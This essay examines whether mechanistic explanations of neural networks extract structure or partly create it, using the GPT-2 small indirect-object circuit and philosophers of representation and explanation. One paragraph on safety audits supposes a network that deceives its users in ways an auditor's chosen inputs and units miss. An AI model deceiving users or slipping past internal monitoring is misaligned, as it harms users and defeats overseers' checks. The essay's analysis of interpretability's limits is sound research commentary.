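# Do mechanistic explanations of neural networks represent the network or reshape it?

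## What is an explanation of a network's internals, and what can the investigator add to it?

A neural network is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on examples. Its developers write the training procedure but not the steps by which the finished network translates a sentence or recognises a face, and they usually cannot say what those steps are. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of research that tries to work out these steps by examining the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes much of this work as reverse engineering: researchers take the network apart, propose a function for each part, and test the proposals. The resulting explanation of the network's internals may be a diagram, a short algorithm, or a list of components and their functions.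 Researchers have not agreed on what such an explanation must contain, and the field still lacks a shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description" (*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, 2026).

Any such explanation is far simpler than the network, and an investigator chose how to simplify it. We can therefore ask, as philosophers have long asked about other sciences, how much of the explanation comes from the network and how much from the investigator.

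### The parts of a network

A network computes with weights and activations. Its weights are numbers set during training, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the input. Its activations are the numbers its units take on while it processes a particular input, so they differ from one input to the next. The units form layers. Each layer multiplies activations from earlier layers by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. Anyone who has the weights can compute every activation exactly, and can also overwrite it. But someone can know all of this arithmetic without knowing what it achieves. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this the strange paradox of the field.

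A language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each token, and each layer adds to these lists. A layer's attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, while its multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a head as computing a weighting over the current position and all earlier ones, using it to gather information from those positions, and adding the result to the current position's list. Researchers say that a head "attends to" a word when it gives that word a large share of the weighting, but this jargon implies no awareness. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model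 that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 in all.

### The investigator's tools

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) sorts the field's methods by whether they only observe the network or change it. One method that only observes is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property, such as the tense of a sentence, from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is available at that place in the network, but the network may not use it.

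An intervention changes an internal value to see what else changes. Often the researcher "patches" in the value that the same component had on a different input. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. These replacements are not interchangeable, because later layers may depend on the component's typical output, and zero would then be an abnormal value for them.

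A feature is a property that researchers take the network to represent, such as the text being in French. They usually identify it with a direction in activation space, where each list of activations is a point and each number in the list has its own dimension. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions among those numbers, which can be present more or less strongly. Single units would have been more convenient, but many of them are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means the property of the input and sometimes the internal pattern that stands for it.

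A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims produces some behaviour. The researcher draws the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges, and picks out a subgraph.

### A circuit from 2022

Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how the network does it. They generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects, and measured the network's performance by its logit difference, which is the raw score for the correct name minus the raw score for the other one. Over more than 100,000 sentences, the average difference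 was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that the network does roughly this using 26 attention heads in seven groups. They found the heads by working backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the network on a test sentence but replaced the activations along one chosen route only with those from a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the route mattered, and they then looked for what fed into it.

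The explanation centres on three of the groups. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. At the final word, "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) pick up that record and pass it to three *name mover heads*, which then attend less to "John" and mostly to "Mary", and copy that name into the output. To find out what the S-inhibition heads were passing on, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences with the names changed or the positions swapped. The logit difference was roughly 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*, where *p* is 1 if the position information is intact and −1 if it is inverted, and *t* does the same for the identity of the name, with 0 for an unrelated name. The position of "John" therefore affected the logit difference more than the identity of the name did.

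The remaining groups are less tidy. *Previous token heads* and *induction heads* provide a second route for recording duplication. *Negative name mover heads* push against the correct answer. The paper's speculative explanation is that hedging lowers the training loss when the network is wrong. The eight *backup name mover heads* were unexpected. Ablating all three regular name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because these backup heads took over the copying.

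To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over the sentences with three unrelated names. They called the circuit faithful to the extent that |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small, where *F* is the average logit difference, *M* the whole network and *C* the circuit running alone. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. This measure of faithfulness is limited because it compares outputs and not the steps that lead to them. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1. Partly for that reason, they also tested for completeness, which requires that ablating the same heads from the circuit and from the network affect both similarly. This held for heads picked at random or a whole group at a time. A deliberate search for bad cases found sets of heads for which the two differed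 by as much as 3.09, which is most of the original effect, and they reported that their circuit failed the hardest tests.

The circuit has nonetheless become a standard test case. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the published heads and their roles as a test bench because those roles had already been assigned. This use does not establish whether a second team starting from scratch would have chosen the same heads.

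### Four contributions

Wang and colleagues contributed four things to the finished account: the choice of question, omission, idealization, and the division into parts. They did not invent the behaviour, and they could not dictate the effects of their interventions. It is easy to lump the four contributions together by calling an explanation "subjective", but it is better to treat them separately because they go wrong in different ways.

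The investigator first chooses what to explain. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, so their explanation covers why the network ranks "Mary" above "John", but not why it produces a name at all. The correct name received an average probability of only 49%, so about half the probability went to other words. They chose the task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm", and they also chose the range of sentences. When they inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, the network put John ahead in 23% of cases, and they noted that what the heads do there lies beyond their analysis. Ablation requires a choice too, because a head's contribution is always measured against a baseline. An average over ordinary test sentences would have preserved the fact that some name occurs twice, which the circuit needs, so they averaged over sentences in which no name is repeated.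 *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines failure instead, using the same network and task; in its run GPT-2 small answered 79.7% of the prompts correctly.

Omission is leaving true details out. Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit is true but incomplete, because it covers only attention heads. They did not study the MLPs, beyond finding that the network could usually do the task without any single MLP after the first layer, but could not do it at all when they ablated all of those MLPs together. The omitted MLPs are therefore necessary to the behaviour. They also kept running during the faithfulness test, so the 87% figure is for the 26 heads plus all the MLPs.

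Idealization differs from omission because it adds something known to be false. The step "strike out any name that occurs twice" is an example, since nothing in the network strikes a name out. The S-inhibition heads lower the attention that "John" receives, and the name movers on average still give only 0.59 of their attention to "Mary". The procedure also returns one name with certainty, although the network returns a spread of probabilities. The label "backup name mover" is another idealization. It implies that eight heads are one kind of thing, but when Wang and colleagues inspected them, they found only four that closely resembled name movers, and one that mostly attended to the wrong name and copied it. An investigator can repair an omission by adding to the account, but has to remove an idealization to make the account literally true. This does not prove that the idealization should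 be removed.

To divide a network into parts, the investigator chooses which units the explanation treats as components. Wang and colleagues used heads, and remarked that an earlier definition of a circuit used features instead. The 2026 study of failures examines the same behaviour using sparse features. These are directions that researchers usually obtain from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The choice of units limits the form that later findings can take. A list of heads has no entry for a function spread over fragments of several heads, and Sharkey and colleagues report that single heads, like single units, often serve several unrelated functions. The investigator also has to decide which units belong to the circuit. Wang and colleagues said that they "arbitrarily" kept the backup heads whose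 effect exceeded 2%, though they added that the exact selection made little difference to the circuit's behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis to be tested against larger and smaller units. They say that researchers tend to assume that the phenomenon is organized at whatever level their method gave promising results.

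### Extracted or made

On one view, these contributions affect only how well we see an explanation that already exists in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that trained networks "contain implicit explanations which can be extracted and understood". A network that handles new cases well must have picked up some structure, and the steps by which it uses that structure are the explanation. A researcher's account is then faithful to the extent that its intermediate stages, and not just its final answer, match the network's own activations, layer by layer, over some range of inputs. Researchers in the field often express the same idea by comparing their work to recovering the source code of a compiled program. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that the best explanation for a given reader depends on the reader's concepts and purposes, but they insist that there is something in the network for an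 explanation to match.

The opposing view is that an explanation is partly a product of the method and the person using it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) states that no single explanation of a network is the correct one. There is a best explanation only after the investigator has decided which questions it must answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. Which explanation is best is then an objective matter, although several incompatible ones may tie. Williams and colleagues similarly doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge a way of dividing it by how well it serves understanding, prediction and intervention. Neither work treats all explanations as equally good. The two camps disagree about whether an explanation can be correct independently of any purpose, and the case for each depends largely on whether a network has natural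 parts.

The disagreement has practical consequences because researchers increasingly offer these explanations as evidence that an AI system is safe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that tests of behaviour may miss a system that behaves well for the wrong reasons, and that examining its internals might reveal those reasons. Sharkey and colleagues hope to monitor internal activations for signs of dangerous reasoning while a system is in use. Suppose an auditor examines a network and reports finding no mechanism for deceiving its users. If the method extracts what is there, the report is evidence about the network, and its strength depends on how reliable the method is. But the auditor also had to decide what would count as deception, which inputs to try and which units to inspect, and could report the same result for a network that deceives in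 a way those decisions left out.

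## What makes one thing a representation of another?

An explanation's simplicity may or may not count against it, depending on what a representation has to do. If a representation has to be a copy, every circuit diagram fails, because a diagram of 26 attention heads leaves out nearly everything the network computes. If the standard is looser, we need to know how much freedom it gives the investigator.

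### Knowledge as a copy

Heinrich Rickert (1863–1936), a German philosopher who built on Kant, opposed throughout his career what he called the copy theory (*Abbildtheorie*), the view that knowing something means depicting a reality independent of the knower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heinrich Rickert* (2013) traces one of his objections to *The Object of Knowledge*, a book he first published in 1892 and kept revising. Rickert granted that the statement "this paper is white" is true because the idea of white reproduces the white of the paper. But he objected that the statement also treats the paper as a thing and whiteness as its property, and nobody sees a "thing" or a "property" in addition to the white. The person judging supplies that form, which the copy theory ignores.

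His other objection is that reality contains too much to copy. This objection underlies Rickert's *The Limits of Concept Formation in Natural Science* (German 1902, English 1986). Rickert called reality a "heterogeneous continuum". *A bird's-eye view of Rickert's philosophy*, the opening chapter of a study of him, explains that reality is a continuum because things shade into one another without sharp boundaries, and heterogeneous because no two things or events are exactly alike. Nobody could finish copying even a small piece of it. The sciences therefore re-mould (*umbilden*) what experience gives them, and only a small fraction of it enters their concepts.

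What a representation includes depends on a principle of selection. A natural scientist keeps what many cases have in common, while a historian keeps what makes one case distinctive and important to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Rickert's example of the Koh-i-noor diamond. A mineralogist sees an instance of a law of crystallization, and a historian sees a unique object connected to British colonial rule in India. Neither is wrong about the diamond, even though they haven't copied it.

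The argument needs some adjustment for neural networks, because a network has a finite number of weights and anyone can copy it perfectly by copying a file. The copy would compute exactly what the original computes without explaining any of it, so copying is not enough for an explanation even where it is possible. A network's behaviour is also finite, but it can cover an enormous number of inputs. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts up to 1,024 of them at once, which allows about 10<sup>4814</sup> different inputs of full length. An investigator can examine only a tiny sample of these, and needs some principle for choosing the sample and deciding what to generalize from it.

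*The Demarcation of Natural and Cultural Science*, a later chapter of the same study, describes concepts as a "conscious distortion" of reality, which is a stronger claim than that they select from it. The inexhaustibility of reality does not support the stronger claim. If nobody can record every detail, then every account omits something, but it does not follow that anything in the account is false. Rickert, though the leading critic of the copy theory, did not think that selection lets us believe what we like, and he still thought that a judgement could be mistaken. He wanted a standard of knowledge that does not depend on the knower, and he found it in truth, understood as a value that holds whether or not anyone acknowledges it, although this standard is not much help to someone checking a circuit.

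### Resemblance and shared structure

A more modest view is that a representation resembles its object in some respects. Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that resemblance does not explain representation. Resemblance is symmetric, so a portrait of the Duke of Wellington resembles him as much as he resembles it, but he does not represent the portrait. Everything also resembles itself as closely as possible, yet hardly anything represents itself. Two cars from the same assembly line are very much alike, but neither is a picture of the other. Goodman concluded that the core of representation is denotation, the relation a name has to its bearer, and that a thing can denote almost anything.

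The argument shows that resemblance is not enough to make one thing a representation of another. It does not settle whether some resemblance makes a representation good once something else has made it a representation.

If a circuit diagram and a network are alike, they are alike in structure, not appearance. In mathematics, a structure is a set of objects together with the relations among them. Two structures are the same (isomorphic) if we can pair their objects one to one so that a relation *R* holds between two objects of the first exactly when the corresponding relation *R*′ holds between their partners in the second. Isomorphism is also symmetric, so Goodman's argument applies to it. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out a further problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that, apart from our own perceptions, we know only the structure of the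 physical world. Newman replied that knowing only its structure would amount to knowing almost nothing.

If we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know only how many things the world contains. Suppose a diagram has three boxes, *d*, *s* and *n*, with an arrow from *d* to *s* and another from *s* to *n*. Its relation is the set of ordered pairs *R* = {(*d*, *s*), (*s*, *n*)}. We can pair *d* with a cup, *s* with a spoon and *n* with a plate, and define *R*′ = {(cup, spoon), (spoon, plate)}. Then *R*′ holds between two of these objects exactly when *R* holds between the boxes paired with them, so the tableware has the same structure as the diagram. We can know this without examining the tableware, because a relation in this sense is only a set of ordered pairs, and any three objects provide all the pairs we need. The same construction works for any diagram and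 any collection with the right number of members.

The usual remedy is to specify the relation in advance. For three attention heads, it could be "replacing what the first head sends directly to the second changes the second head's output". Three objects give nine ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, so there are 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 possible relations among them. Six of these form a chain like the one in the diagram, one for each order of the three heads. The claim that the heads form a chain can now be false, because an experiment determines which of the 512 the specified relation is. If the diagram also names the head that each box stands for, only one of the 512 matches it. The claim rules out fewer possibilities than these numbers imply, because information in a transformer passes only from earlier layers to later ones. If the three heads are in different layers, that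 rule alone leaves only eight possible relations.

This remedy works, but it gives up the idea that shared structure by itself makes the diagram a representation. Somebody had to decide what the arrows stand for. (A similar worry affects claims that a network computes a particular algorithm, where a free enough translation makes a match trivial.)

### Bringing in the user

If neither resemblance nor structure determines what a thing represents, the person who uses it may do so. Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, proposed in *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality* (2004) that representation is a four-place relation in which *S* uses *X* to represent *W* for purposes *P*. Wang and colleagues, for instance, use a diagram to represent GPT-2 small in order to explain how it chooses a name. Giere's account deals with Goodman's symmetry problem, because they do not use GPT-2 small to represent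 the diagram. Giere kept a role for similarity, but in his account the scientist chooses in which respects *X* and *W* should be similar, and how closely.

Bas van Fraassen held in *Scientific Representation* (2008) that nothing represents anything unless someone uses, makes or takes it to do so. One of his examples is a map. To find your way with it, you have to locate yourself on it, and the map alone doesn't show where you are. Similarly, a reader can't test a circuit diagram without knowing which network it describes, how its makers numbered the layers, and which inputs they had in mind.

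In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* (2004), Mauricio Suárez gave two necessary conditions for *A* to represent *B*. People's use of *A* must direct them towards *B*, and *A* must allow competent and informed people to draw specific conclusions about *B*. The conclusions need not be true, which is sensible, since a wrong diagram of a network is still a diagram of that network. But Suárez deliberately left open how a user gets from *A* to a conclusion about *B*, the step where an investigator has the most choice.

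Roman Frigg and James Nguyen's DEKI account, set out in *The Fiction View of Models Reloaded* (2016), fills in that step. DEKI stands for denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. We can apply the account to a simplified diagram of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, with three boxes labelled "duplicate token heads", "S-inhibition heads" and "name mover heads", and an arrow from each box to the next.

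1. *Denotation.* The diagram as a whole stands for GPT-2 small, and each box stands for particular heads in it. The middle box, for example, denotes the four S-inhibition heads. The people who draw the diagram stipulate this, much as parents name a child.
2. *Exemplification.* A thing exemplifies a property if it has the property and also serves to draw attention to it. A tailor's swatch has a colour, a weave and a size, but it is a sample only of the first two. The circuit diagram also has many properties, such as the width of its boxes, that a reader should disregard. Boxes on paper do not literally send each other anything, so the user first has to interpret the boxes as components and the arrows as connections. On that interpretation, the diagram has and highlights the property that the second component receives input from the first.
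3. *Keying-up.* A key converts the highlighted properties into properties that the target might have. On a map, the key may convert one centimetre into one kilometre. Here it could convert an arrow into the following: when we replace the activations along this route with those from sentences with three unrelated names, the logit difference falls by more than some stated amount, on average over the test sentences.
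4. *Imputation.* The user ascribes the converted property to the target. In this case the user claims that the route from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers has that effect in GPT-2 small. The network may lack the property, and the diagram then misrepresents it.

Most possible disagreements about this diagram concern its key. For example, the diagram has no box for the MLPs. If the key defines a missing box as "this component makes no difference to the behaviour", the diagram is false, because GPT-2 small needs its MLPs for this task. If the key defines it as "we did not study this component", the diagram makes no claim about the MLPs, and their importance is no objection to it. The diagram looks the same in both cases, so a reader without the key cannot tell which claim to check.

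### From meaning to accuracy

These accounts all give the user a good deal of control over what a diagram means. It is tempting to infer that the user also controls whether the diagram is accurate, roughly as follows:

1. The user decides what the diagram denotes and which key applies to it.
2. The diagram is accurate or inaccurate only relative to a denotation and a key.
3. Therefore the user decides whether the diagram is accurate.

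Both premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow. The diagram's accuracy depends on its content and on the state of the network. The user's decisions determine the content but do not change the network, so once the content is fixed, only the network determines whether the diagram is accurate.

Suppose someone draws the arrows backwards, from the name movers to the duplicate token heads. Under the key above, this means that the name movers send the duplicate token heads something that affects the output. That is false, because the duplicate token heads are in earlier layers and run before the name movers. The person could make the drawing accurate by redefining the arrows to mean "runs later than", but it would then express a different claim, and the original claim would still be false.

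The inference probably appeals to people because the user's decisions do bear on accuracy less directly. The user's purpose determines how much accuracy is enough. The 87% of performance that Wang and colleagues' circuit kept may be plenty for someone who wants a rough idea of how GPT-2 small picks a name, but far too little for someone who has to predict its rare mistakes. Their purposes don't change the 87%. Using different replacement values in the ablation might well have changed it, but the network would have determined that number too.

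It also matters when the investigator chooses the key. An investigator who chooses it after seeing the results can look for whatever relation the network happens to show and claim that the arrows meant that all along. The diagram will be accurate, like our diagram of the tableware, but accuracy will be so easy to achieve that it provides almost no evidence that the diagram has captured anything of interest. This is a serious danger, and Newman's objection shows how far it can go if nothing restricts the key. But it doesn't show that the investigator decides whether a diagram is accurate under a key chosen beforehand.

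An investigator can make a false diagram true without changing what it means only by changing the network. With enough further training, one might get GPT-2 small to route information as the diagram shows, just as builders make a house match a plan. This would literally reshape the network because it would change the weights, which reinterpreting the diagram does not do.

Including a user in an account of representation does not settle whether explanations are extracted from a network or partly made. Proponents of either view can accept that people stipulate what boxes and arrows mean, and a theory of representation cannot establish whether a network has natural parts.

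### Does the network itself represent anything?

Researchers use the word "represent" for two different relations. They say that a diagram represents a network, and that a network represents things outside it, such as the order of names in a sentence or the shape of a protein. *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (Kieval, 2026) concerns the second relation, specifically whether a network that scientists use to predict a natural phenomenon represents that phenomenon in the way a scientific model does.

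Kieval divides theories of representation into two families. In substantive theories, some relation between the representation and its target, such as similarity, shared structure or denotation, explains why we can learn about one from the other. Kieval counts the theories of Giere, van Fraassen, and Frigg and Nguyen as substantive, despite the role they give to users. Deflationary theories, such as Suárez's, involve no such relation and concern only the practices by which people justify their inferences. Kieval argues that networks with a general-purpose design do not meet the substantive theories' conditions for representation. A scientist who uses a traditional model divides it into parts and interprets each part as standing for something in the target. Someone who uses a network to predict the weather normally just reads off the prediction, without interpreting the network's parts in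 this way.

On the deflationary side, Kieval considers the proposal of Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022) that an inference from a model to its target needs five kinds of support. The user must be able to derive a conclusion from the model, give the model's elements an empirical meaning, show that the model bears on the question under this interpretation, justify the measurements, and know of nothing that defeats the conclusion. General-purpose networks lack the second, which the proposal calls characterization. Dropping this requirement would let any inference from one thing to another count, which would make the notion of representation nearly empty. Kieval instead looks at how scientists design a network. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is designed to push its estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality (no side of a triangle is longer than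 the other two together). Building in such knowledge of the target gives scientists some reason, though not a conclusive one, to think that what the network has learned reflects real structure in proteins.

Kieval thinks probes and activation patching do not fill the gap because they are "directed at the wrong target". Researchers use them to try to show that a network uses certain information and that this information affects its predictions. That explains the network but does not by itself give scientists a usable account of proteins or the weather. The network is the right target, though, for someone who wants to understand the network itself. A circuit diagram also has separate parts with a stated interpretation, which Kieval finds missing from the ordinary use of networks. It can therefore be a scientific representation of a network even if the network is not a scientific representation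 of anything.

The two relations can also differ in accuracy, since an explanation can accurately represent a network that misrepresents the world. For example, a diagram could correctly trace how a language model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", even though the capital is Canberra.

A network's learned representations and an investigator's diagram of the network also differ in who uses them. Kieval remarks that the network itself uses its learned representations, since its later layers act on them. Giere's and van Fraassen's theories are hard to apply to this case because, in those theories, users have purposes and take one thing to stand for another, and nobody has shown that the layers of GPT-2 small do either. An investigator can simply stipulate that a box on a diagram stands for the S-inhibition heads, but Wang and colleagues needed an experiment to support the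 claim that the output of those heads carries the position of "John".

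## How much may an explanation leave out or distort?

An accurate diagram of a network may explain nothing people want to know about it. A drawing of all GPT-2 small's attention heads, layer by layer, would not show why the network continues the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". Wang and colleagues' account does seem to explain this, but it omits most of the network, and its central step, striking out the repeated name, never literally happens. Whether these are faults depends on what counts as an explanation.

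### Causes, or descriptions of causes

On the *ontic* view, which the philosophers Wesley Salmon and Carl Craver have defended, the explanation of an event consists of the facts that brought it about, whether or not anyone has described them. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) describes the words and diagrams in a scientific paper, on this view, as a concession to the way we communicate. On the *epistemic* view, which William Bechtel defends, an explanation is something people make, such as a text, a diagram or a simulation, to understand a phenomenon. On this view, cells divided for billions of years before there was any explanation of how they do it.

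Part of this dispute is about the word "explain", which applies both to causes (a short circuit explains the fire) and to people (an engineer explained the fire). Each side can also accept much of the other's view, since Bechtel does not think a diagram of the wrong mechanism is a good explanation, and Craver does not think scientists should publish unreadable diagrams. They still disagree about whether leaving things out can make an explanation better. If the explanation is the causes themselves, a simpler description may be easier to use but cannot explain more. If it is a means of understanding, omission may be part of how it explains.

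Both views allow for the investigator's interests. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, uses the mechanists' method to divide neural networks into working parts. Rabiza says that practical considerations and the interests of the people concerned determine where this division stops.

### Why "Mary" rather than what?

Before developing his theory that representation depends on users, van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (van Fraassen, 1980) that explanation depends on the questioner. On his account, an explanation answers a why-question, and the same words can express several such questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve, and then "because he was hungry" is a good answer. It can also mean why he ate the apple rather than another fruit in the garden, which his hunger doesn't explain.

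Van Fraassen therefore represented a why-question as a triple ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩. Here *P* is the fact to be explained. *X* is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that usually includes *P* itself. *R* is a relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as an answer. A good answer has to favour *P* over the rest of *X*.

The contrast class matters a great deal for the sentence about Mary and John. Suppose only two components of a much simpler network affect which word it predicts next. Component A adds 4 to the score of every name in the sentence, and component B subtracts 3 from the score of any name that appears twice. Without these components, "Mary" and "John" would each score 10 and "the" would score 12.

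| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | "Mary" minus "John" | "Mary" minus "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both components | 14 | 11 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Without A | 10 | 7 | 12 | 3 | −2 |
| Without B | 14 | 14 | 12 | 0 | 2 |

When the network outputs "Mary", component B explains why it prefers "Mary" to "John", and component A explains why it prefers "Mary" to "the". Neither component makes any difference to the preference the other explains.

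The roles are less cleanly separated in GPT-2 small. Its S-inhibition heads do roughly the job of component B, but the attention they divert from "John" goes mostly to "Mary", so they probably raise the score of "Mary" too. The name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, and presumably raise the scores of names in general relative to other words. Something in the model must also detect that "gave a drink to" calls for a recipient. Wang and colleagues did not look for it, and could not have found it with their measure. They measured the difference between the scores of "Mary" and "John", which stays the same when a component raises both equally.

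Van Fraassen illustrated the relevance relation with an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. A man dies in a road accident. A physician gives the cause as haemorrhage, a carriage-builder blames the brakes, and a town planner blames the tall shrubs at the turning. Van Fraassen argued that, in a certain sense, these answers do not combine into one full explanation. The planner holds the state of the brakes fixed and asks what would have happened with lower shrubs, while the carriage-builder holds the shrubs fixed and varies the brakes.

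Researchers make the same choice when they decide which parts of a network may respond to an ablation. Wang and colleagues let the backup heads respond when they ablated the three main name movers, and the logit difference hardly fell. If they had held the backup heads to their usual outputs, it would presumably have fallen much further. The answer to how much the name movers matter therefore depends on whether the backup heads may respond.

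Van Fraassen argues that explanation would depend on a question even if we had unlimited information. An omniscient being would have everything needed to answer any particular request for an explanation, but the information would not "in and by itself" be an explanation. Similarly, anyone who has the weights of GPT-2 small is nearly omniscient about that network, but still needs a question before they can explain anything about it.

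### Could anything then explain anything?

Philip Kitcher and Salmon made the best-known objection to this theory in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987, reprinted in 1997). Van Fraassen's formal definition of a question puts no limit on *R*. We can therefore use the same trick that gave the tableware the structure of a circuit diagram: take any true statement *A* and let *R* be the relation that holds only between *A* and the pair ⟨*P*, *X*⟩. *A* is then by definition the only relevant answer. If *A* is "GPT-2 small came out in 2019", the year of release becomes the explanation of why the network prefers "Mary" to "John".

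Kitcher and Salmon's own example is the death of John F. Kennedy. Let *P* be that he died on 22 November 1963, let *X* contain the other days of that year, and let *R* be astral influence. A true description of the planets' positions could then count as an explanation of why he died on that date.

Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, reply that van Fraassen had already ruled this out. He wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that context determines only which of the scientifically relevant factors are explanatory. Since astrology is not an accepted science, he too would reject the question about Kennedy. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also concludes that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of the role of context. Van Fraassen's text seems to support the defenders, though the restriction is missing from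 his formal definition, where Kitcher and Salmon looked for it.

Kitcher and Salmon maintained, however, that bringing in context does not remove the traditional problems of explanation, one of which is to say what makes a factor relevant. Van Fraassen's restriction leaves that to the theories accepted at the time. Lloyd and Anderson accept the consequence that someone with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence ought not to reject the question. Salmon wanted a firmer standard of relevance and hoped to find it in Peter Railton's *ideal explanatory text*, an imagined complete account of everything objectively relevant to an event, of which real explanations convey fragments. Lloyd and Anderson answer that this would change nothing in practice, because we can only judge what the ideal text contains by the theories we already accept.

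That answer is less convincing for neural networks. We have little accepted theory about what matters inside them, but experiments can make up for much of this. We can require that *R* hold only where a stated intervention, with stated things held fixed, would change which member of *X* the network favours. This rules out the planets, because the same weights give the same scores for the same sentence wherever the planets are. It also rules out the year of release. The investigator still chooses the intervention, but can no longer make a factor relevant just by calling it relevant.

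### Two rules for omission

Michael Strevens proposed a rule for what an explanation should leave out in *Depth* (2008). We start with a true and detailed description of the causes of an event, from which we can deduce that the event occurs. We then delete details, or make them vaguer, as long as we can still deduce the event in a way that follows the actual causal process. Whatever we cannot delete made a difference to the event, and the rest does not belong in the explanation. If a ball breaks a window, we can delete the ball's colour, but we can only make its weight vaguer, from "412 grams" to "heavy enough, at that speed, to break the glass".

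Strevens tests what belongs in an explanation by deleting statements from a description rather than removing parts of the network. If we remove the name movers from GPT-2 small, it still predicts "Mary" because the backup heads take over, so by that test the name movers hardly matter. If we delete them from a description of an ordinary run, we can no longer deduce the result, because the backup heads did little of the copying in that run. Strevens's test therefore keeps the name movers in the explanation, which seems correct, since they did most of the copying.

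Craver and David Kaplan state a different norm in *Are More Details Better?* (2020), which is that more *relevant* details make an explanation better. An explanation of why *P* occurred rather than *P*′ is complete when it includes all and only the factors relevant to that contrast. Roughly, a component is relevant if changing it can make the difference between *P* and *P*′. Critics had accused philosophers of mechanism, and Craver in particular, of holding that every added detail improves an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies this, saying that a complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons for omitting details.

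These rules differ on abstraction. For Strevens, replacing "412 grams" with "heavy enough" improves the explanation, because the exact weight made no difference. Craver and Kaplan accept that abstraction makes an account more general or easier to grasp, but they do not count these as explanatory virtues. Specifying a precise contrast narrows the difference between the rules, because it excludes many of the same details. If the question is why the window broke rather than stayed whole, the exact weight is irrelevant under either rule.

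We can see this with the negative name mover heads, which push against the correct answer. If the question is why GPT-2 small ranks "Mary" above "John", neither rule requires an explanation to mention these heads, because "Mary" would lead by even more without them. If the question is why the average logit difference is 3.56 and not higher, both rules require mentioning them. The network cannot do the task without its MLPs, so an explanation that covers only attention heads is incomplete under both rules, even for the coarser question. Strevens might accept one true sentence about what the MLPs contribute, if it restored the deduction, but Wang and colleagues did not have one.

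So once the investigator has chosen a question, which parts are relevant to it is a matter of fact. The investigator has to specify the contrast, the inputs and what to hold fixed, and has to supply a list of candidate parts, which the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta would say is partly the scientist's creation. After that, the claim that the MLPs do not matter is wrong, even if it would be convenient.

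### Useful falsehoods

As stated, neither rule for omission covers false statements. Scientists deliberately include many of these in their explanations, and Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that some contribute to understanding because of the way they are false. Her standard example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure *P* and volume *V* of a gas to its amount *n* and temperature *T* (*R* is a constant). The law treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up negligible space and do not attract one another. No such molecules exist, but the imaginary gas exemplifies a dependence of pressure on volume and temperature that real gases share and that the details of real molecules would obscure. Such an account is "true enough" if its departures from the truth do not matter for how we use it.

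Physicists can check when they don't matter. A more exact equation for gases has the form

*PV*/*nRT* = 1 + *B*/*v* + *C*/*v*<sup>2</sup> + …,

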